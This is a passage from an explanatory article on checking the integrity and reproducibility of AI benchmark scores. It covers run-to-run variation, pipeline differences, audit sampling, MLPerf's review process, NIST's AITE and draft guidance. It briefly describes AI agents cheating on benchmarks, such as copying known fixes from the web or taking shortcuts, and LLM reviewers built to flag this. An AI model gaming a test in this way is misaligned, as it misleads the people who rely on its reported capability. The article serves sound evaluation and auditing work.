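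In the first test, the model judged four solutions to each problem, then judged them again shortly afterwards. Zhu and Zhang compared the two orderings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of 0.90 and got 0.40. In the second test, they repeated 100 requests a day later, each for a ranking of ten solutions. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did.

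In both tests, every request received a response and there were no retries. In the second test, a digest confirmed that all 100 requests were identical to the originals. The provider's metadata hadn't changed. An auditor who looked only at these execution records would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that they largely caused the first failure themselves. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The model's estimates typically moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many solutions were so close that this was enough to reorder them. The 99% requirement was also strict. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and reversing even one counts as a complete failure. The model put the same solution first in 95 of the 100 rankings and ordered 98.6% of the pairs the same way.

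Follow-up experiments ruled out an overnight update as the cause, since rankings made on the same day matched 80.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for rankings made on different days. The experiments also found similar problems at three other providers, with same-day agreement across all four ranging from 74% to 88%. Some providers return a "fingerprint" that identifies the version of their system, but it did little to explain the differences. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, and answers with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than the rest. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only 88% of DeepSeek's rankings matched.

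These figures don't show how much a benchmark total would vary, because a pass or fail can change in far fewer ways than a ranking of ten items. The figures apply more directly to re-scoring with a judging model. If the judge runs on a shared service, two honest people can give it identical outputs and get different scores.

Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring ordinary variation in a small pilot before setting a threshold. For a re-run of M, that would mean running some tasks twice under the same conditions and counting how many results change. They also suggest combining several calls into one measurement. In their simulation, combining five rankings raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%.

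### One benchmark, several pipelines

Berriche and colleagues examined what happens when the procedure changes as well as the outputs. They tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, first using a reconstruction of each benchmark's original pipeline (prompt, settings, scoring and totalling) and then using a more standardised one.

Some of the largest differences came from scoring the same outputs in a different way. On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave 1,000 answers, but the original software could parse only two, both of them correct. The software divided by the number of parsed answers and reported 100.0%, while dividing by all 1,000 gives 0.2%. Under the standardised pipeline, the model scored 70.9%. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the stored ones exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to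 match.

Correcting other faults required new outputs. RedSage-Bench included an instruction to stop at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced before answering. Removing this instruction and allowing enough room for the model's reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

The study also shows why rebuilding an evaluation from its description is difficult. Berriche and colleagues identified nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks and found that the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72. The documentation was also sometimes wrong. The paper for the CyberMetric benchmark specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the published program always picks the most likely token. For Primus-Merged, this difference changed the score by 40 points and altered the result on 274 of the 500 questions. A checker who followed the paper and one who ran the program would get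 very different scores, although neither had made a mistake.

Nine of the ten models also moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. To see whether this depended on the particular questions, Berriche and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement and compares both pipelines on the same draw. Every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the 5,000 draws.

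The bootstrap doesn't cover variation between repeated outputs, which was not measured. That variation could hardly explain an 80-point gap, but it might account for some of the smaller ranking changes. The standardised pipeline also involved debatable choices, such as whether to give partial credit, so its scores are not necessarily the correct ones.

### What to conclude from a match or a mismatch

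A different score on a re-run does not prove tampering, since chance, a change by the provider or an unrecorded setting may have caused it. A checker who finds a large gap should re-score the stored outputs for the tasks whose results changed and read the transcripts. If an output recorded as a pass fails when the original scorer marks it again, the checker has found a specific false entry, which is much stronger evidence of tampering than a lower total.

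A re-run that matches the original result does not prove that result correct, because both runs may share the same fault. SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, limited answers to five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service required a limit of at least 16 for GPT-5.4, so every request failed. The scorer then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few that happened to be right, and gave the model 0.3%. A re-run with the same limit would presumably have given almost the same score. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

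The reported score can also be correct even if nobody ran the evaluation. If M's previous version scored 69%, a dishonest tester could guess 70% for M and publish it with invented transcripts. A later re-run that gives 70% would be good evidence of what M can do, but it would not show whether the first run took place.

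## Audits, leaderboard rules and official guidance

In an audit, someone other than the tester re-runs tests and checks the saved records, usually with access to material that isn't public. Because an audit combines these methods, a false record that passes one check may fail another.

### Auditing a recorded result

For the run in which M solved 350 of 500 tasks, an audit might go like this:

1. The auditor obtains the tester's plan and task manifest and compares their digests with the ones published before the run. If the tester published none, the plan may date from afterwards, and the auditor notes this.
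2. The auditor matches both documents to the logs. All 500 tasks should appear with the planned number of attempts, and the scaffold and scorer should have the expected digests. The auditor also asks for the logs of M's other runs on the benchmark.
3. The auditor draws transcripts at random and reads them for copied solutions, truncated answers and tool outputs that make no sense.
4. The auditor re-scores the stored outputs. If the scorer is an ordinary program, this can cover all 500.
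5. The auditor re-runs a subset of tasks with the recorded settings and compares the results task by task.
6. The auditor reports every exception, its effect on the score, and any step that the tester's records didn't allow.

The auditor does the quick comparisons first because they can make the slow ones pointless. If the log contains 477 scores instead of 500, there is little reason to re-run 50 tasks. The auditor should also choose which tasks to re-run only after receiving the whole log.

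Step 2 is easier if the tester labelled each run at the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to tag their logs with each run's purpose (debugging, development or final test) and how it relates to the others, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. Without these labels, a tester can see the scores of four disappointing runs and then describe those runs as debugging.

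A useful report gives specific findings, such as "Three of 129 transcripts contained a fix copied from the web, and the tester had no logs for two earlier runs", rather than just "independently audited". Readers can also estimate from these figures that about 12 in 500 transcripts would contain a copied fix, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from four to 30.

### How many records to check

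Suppose D of the N records are false and the auditor draws n at random, never drawing the same one twice. The probability of missing all the false ones is:

> P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose ten of 500 records are false and an auditor samples 129 at random. The probability that the sample contains no false records is C(490, 129)/C(500, 129), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n records from N. This equals 371/500 × 370/499 × … × 362/491, or about 0.049, so the auditor has a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record. With a sample of 128, the chance is just under 95%.

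| False records among 500 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 69 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 1 | 475 |

An auditor who reads 129 of the 500 records and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 500 are false, and so that the score is inflated by less than two percentage points. That is enough for most purposes. But if M needed 70.0% to win a contract and scored exactly that, a single false pass would change the outcome, and the auditor would have to check nearly all the records to be likely to find it.

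If the auditor is worried only about inflated scores, sampling from the 350 recorded passes is more efficient. A sample of 90 has a 95% chance of including at least one of ten false passes. Sampling only passes would miss a developer who had changed passes to failures to keep a dangerous skill below a threshold.

All these figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognises each one only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the ten in a sample of 129 drops from 95% to about 75%. The auditor may never recognise a forged transcript that matches its score, however large the sample, which is one reason for the re-run in step 5.

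### Having language models read the transcripts

Reading 129 transcripts is slow when an agent may take thousands of steps on one task, and a sample is likely to miss a form of cheating that occurs once in 500 attempts. CAISI's AI review tool helps with both problems, and people then check its findings. NIST describes how its staff developed the tool.

CAISI began with reviewer models that were deliberately oversensitive, flagging any internet search and any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flagged passages and tightened the instructions, adding examples of what did and didn't count as cheating on each benchmark. The models returned the numbers of the messages containing suspicious behaviour, so that a person could go straight to them. CAISI stored the human verdicts and reused them to test later versions of the system.

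CAISI has several models review each transcript independently. During development, disagreements between the models revealed unclear rules. CAISI still combines their verdicts in the final system to reduce the effect of any one model's occasional mistakes and to show how confident the reviewers are.

The reviewers also need information that the transcript may not contain. They had trouble working out whether an agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them whether it had. On hacking exercises, where the agent must find text that may be hidden in many different ways, they often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts. Giving them the benchmark's own solution made them much more reliable. CAISI would like benchmark makers to supply solutions in a standard format, perhaps only on request, since a published solution can end up in a model's training data.

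Human confirmation corrects false alarms but not missed problems, because people read only the transcripts that a model has flagged. To estimate how much the system misses, an auditor must also read some unflagged transcripts. The International Network similarly recommends that evaluators compare automated reviewers with human labels on a representative sample.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Few readers audit scores themselves, so they rely on the tester, a leaderboard or an outside testing body. Each option requires them to trust different people.

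| Arrangement | Whom the reader trusts | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported result with published logs | The tester, for the logs being genuine and complete | Totals, scores and transcripts |
| Leaderboard that verifies submissions | The operator and its reviewers, and the submitter for anything they didn't check | Whatever the leaderboard publishes |
| Sequestered testing by an outside body | The testing body, and the provider if the model runs on its servers | Very little while the questions stay secret |

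According to NIST, SWE-bench's public logs let outsiders assess how the version-history loophole had affected old results. Checking logs does not require rerunning the model, so it works even if the provider has since withdrawn that model. The submitters supplied the logs themselves, however, so a search finds problems that an honest submitter overlooked but may find nothing wrong in a carefully forged log.

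### How MLPerf verifies submissions

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast hardware and software train and run AI models. As with leaderboards that rank models by ability, submitters have an incentive to inflate their results, because a chip maker that comes first can sell more chips. The May 2024 version of the submission rules from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf, sets out a detailed review process.

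Submitters upload their code, a description of the system, the scripts that run the test and the resulting logs. For inference tests, the logs must come from a standard program that sends the requests and times the replies. Submitters receive the random seeds for this program about a week before the deadline, which leaves little time to tune a system to one sequence of requests. In the stricter divisions, they also run compliance tests and must explain any possible problems those tests find.

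Each submitter then reviews at least one competitor's submission, and any objection must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. A committee that includes all the submitters decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by vote. Members may vote on their own results, and the rules justify this as a practical "balance of interests" among rivals. If a vote is tied and no neutral official is willing to break the tie, a random number generator decides the outcome.

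Some submissions are also audited. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes an audit that takes between four hours and several days. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the submitter's machine, and compares its processors, memory and software with the submitted description. The auditor then picks some of the benchmarks, at random if preferred, and has the submitter rerun them with the submitted code. By convention, a speed difference of more than 2% counts as material.

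The auditor can also test whether the system is returning stored answers instead of running the model. The submitter makes a small change to the model, such as removing a layer, and reruns the test. A system that runs the model should become much less accurate but take about the same time. If the system stays accurate, its answers probably didn't come from the model. An auditor of coding agents could adapt this test by altering a task so that the published fix no longer works, then checking which agents submit it anyway.

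MLPerf's 2% tolerance works less well for capability scores. In the earlier re-run, M solved 340 tasks instead of 350, which is 2.9% fewer, but ordinary variation could easily explain the difference. A leaderboard that applied this tolerance would flag many honest submitters.

MLPerf publishes the code and results but keeps the committee's deliberations confidential, and it later deletes the private repository that held the submissions. Readers can therefore see which results passed review, but not which objections the committee rejected. After publication, any member of MLCommons can challenge a result. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the challenge, and if they think it has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

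MLCommons (2026) announced that a new suite for generative AI, MLPerf Endpoints, would accept submissions at any time from the second quarter of 2026 because a twice-yearly schedule was too slow for buyers, but promised to keep peer review and audits. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* links every data point to a report on the system and the run. The tools in MLCommons' *Submission Generation* assemble the required files, including the compliance results, and check them automatically before the upload.

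A company can use an MLPerf benchmark without review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* then require the word "unverified" next to each result. Only members and approved test partners may submit results for review, so a university group outside the consortium has to use this label however carefully it ran the benchmark.

### AITE and testing on hidden data

NIST (2026) calls itself a "neutral 3rd party" in AITE, which launched in July 2026. A developer that volunteers a model for testing can't drop tasks the model does badly on or change the total score. It also can't test the model repeatedly in private on the same questions, because it doesn't have access to them.

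So far the programme is small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that confine electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curating variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs different kinds of mistake |

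At launch, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* had results from a single model, called "Example Model 1". NIST planned to begin the evaluation period in August 2026 and plans to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases, with no fixed dates. It warns readers not to expect similar performance on new tasks and says that a result is not an endorsement.

NIST posts results for every submitted system, along with the name of the organisation that submitted it, and plans a summary report at least once a year. Publishing everything makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, provided that it can't submit under another name. But the planned tables give scores and uncertainty for each dataset, not the outcome of each trial. An outsider who suspects a scoring bug in the genome test couldn't check any of its 10,000 trials. NIST could make outsiders less dependent on its own scoring by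 publishing a digest of its logs and letting an independent auditor draw a sample. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor as well, but a false result would go undetected only if NIST and the auditor made the same mistake or colluded.

The hidden data also doesn't prove which model NIST tested, so the name in the table still depends on the developer's word.

### What official guidance asks for

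Three official documents ask evaluators for records or reproducible results, but none of them requires an audit like the one described above.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Documented settings, tracked results, task-level scores and, as an emerging practice, transcripts | No |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | Published July 2026 | Full logs, including the judge's, with versions, provider and settings | No |
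| Appendix 3 of the safety chapter, EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Part of a code that developers may sign | Evaluations that demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Only as a commitment by signatories |

NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026 and describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The text still appears to be a draft, since the International Network's July guidance links to the January version. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports releasing transcripts but recommends that NIST go further and treat them as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. The researchers had checked transcripts from tau-bench, the customer-service test, for broken rules. The most common violations across all the models were incorrect charges and refunds, which a total score would not have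 revealed. They also recommend running every task several times (they used five runs) so that readers can tell a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably.

The International Network's guidance is the most specific about records. It recommends that evaluators keep the inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, the judging model's logs, and the exact revision of the evaluation code. It mainly covers automated tests of models and leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents. It also does not specify which of its practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

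It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, which can reveal that a model is being served in a degraded state. This would have caught several of the provider faults that Epoch AI found. But it also makes the evaluation less independent, because evaluators who look for bugs only when their score disagrees with the developer's will tend to correct errors that lower the score and overlook errors that bring it into line. Checking a few results that agree would help.

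Signing the EU's Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law whether or not a developer signs the Code. Reproducibility is the part of Appendix 3 most relevant to records, because nobody can repeat a run whose settings are lost.

### Should audit trails be compulsory?

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of a manual review of the benchmark, any unstated requirements that the tests enforce, the precautions against leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The same would apply to companies' private benchmarks.

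The case rests on how much people rely on scores they can't examine. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Yet benchmarks keep turning out to be flawed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, when its own audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken. It published the finding but didn't list the broken tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores with those tasks excluded. Private benchmarks are even harder to check. OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE, an internal test whose tasks nobody outside the company can examine.

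Most of Ganhotra's list, though, concerns the benchmark's quality, and so the validity of its scores. An employee who changed task 217 from fail to pass could still publish the result with every item on the list. To protect correspondence as well, the trail must also include the run record, with its task-level scores, transcripts and digests.

Auditing every score would be expensive. If a person needs 20 minutes for each transcript, reviewing a sample of 129 takes 43 hours, before any re-running. Requiring an audit for every score would drive students and small companies off leaderboards but hardly affect the largest developers. This is a good argument against compulsory audits but a weaker one against compulsory records, since the harness can write most of the record automatically. A leaderboard could require the full record from everyone and audit only a few submissions, chosen at random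 or because they rank near the top. Submitters who don't know whether they will be audited have a reason to keep all their records in order.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because some transcripts aren't safe to publish. A tester can release a representative subset, as NIST suggests, or let an auditor see the material under a non-disclosure agreement, as in MLPerf. Either approach lets a company keep its secrets, but the public learns about the withheld material only through the auditor.

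Readers of audited results depend on an auditor who may have reasons to be lenient, such as wanting the developer's business again. Companies competing in MLPerf have a motive to find faults in each other's work, but two that review each other every round could also become lenient. An auditor's access may also be limited. If an MLPerf auditor can't connect to a machine directly, they have to watch a shared screen while the submitter types the commands.

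A leaderboard can reduce the need to trust an auditor by choosing and paying the auditor itself and by publishing the audit's exceptions in full. It can also test the auditor by planting a few false records and counting how many the audit finds. Attested audits reduce the need for trust further for tests that fit inside an enclave, but they require trusting the hardware maker. All of these measures still require trusting somebody, but without an audit, readers have to rely on the developer alone, which has the most to gain from a high score.

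MLPerf's "unverified" label suggests a compromise that Ganhotra's norm would not allow. A leaderboard could list any result, but mark separately whether the submitter has supplied a full record and whether anyone has checked it. A student could then publish a score without paying for an audit, and a government buyer could consider only results with checked full records. The label works only if people report it with the score, and the news reports of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 show how easily a qualification gets left out.
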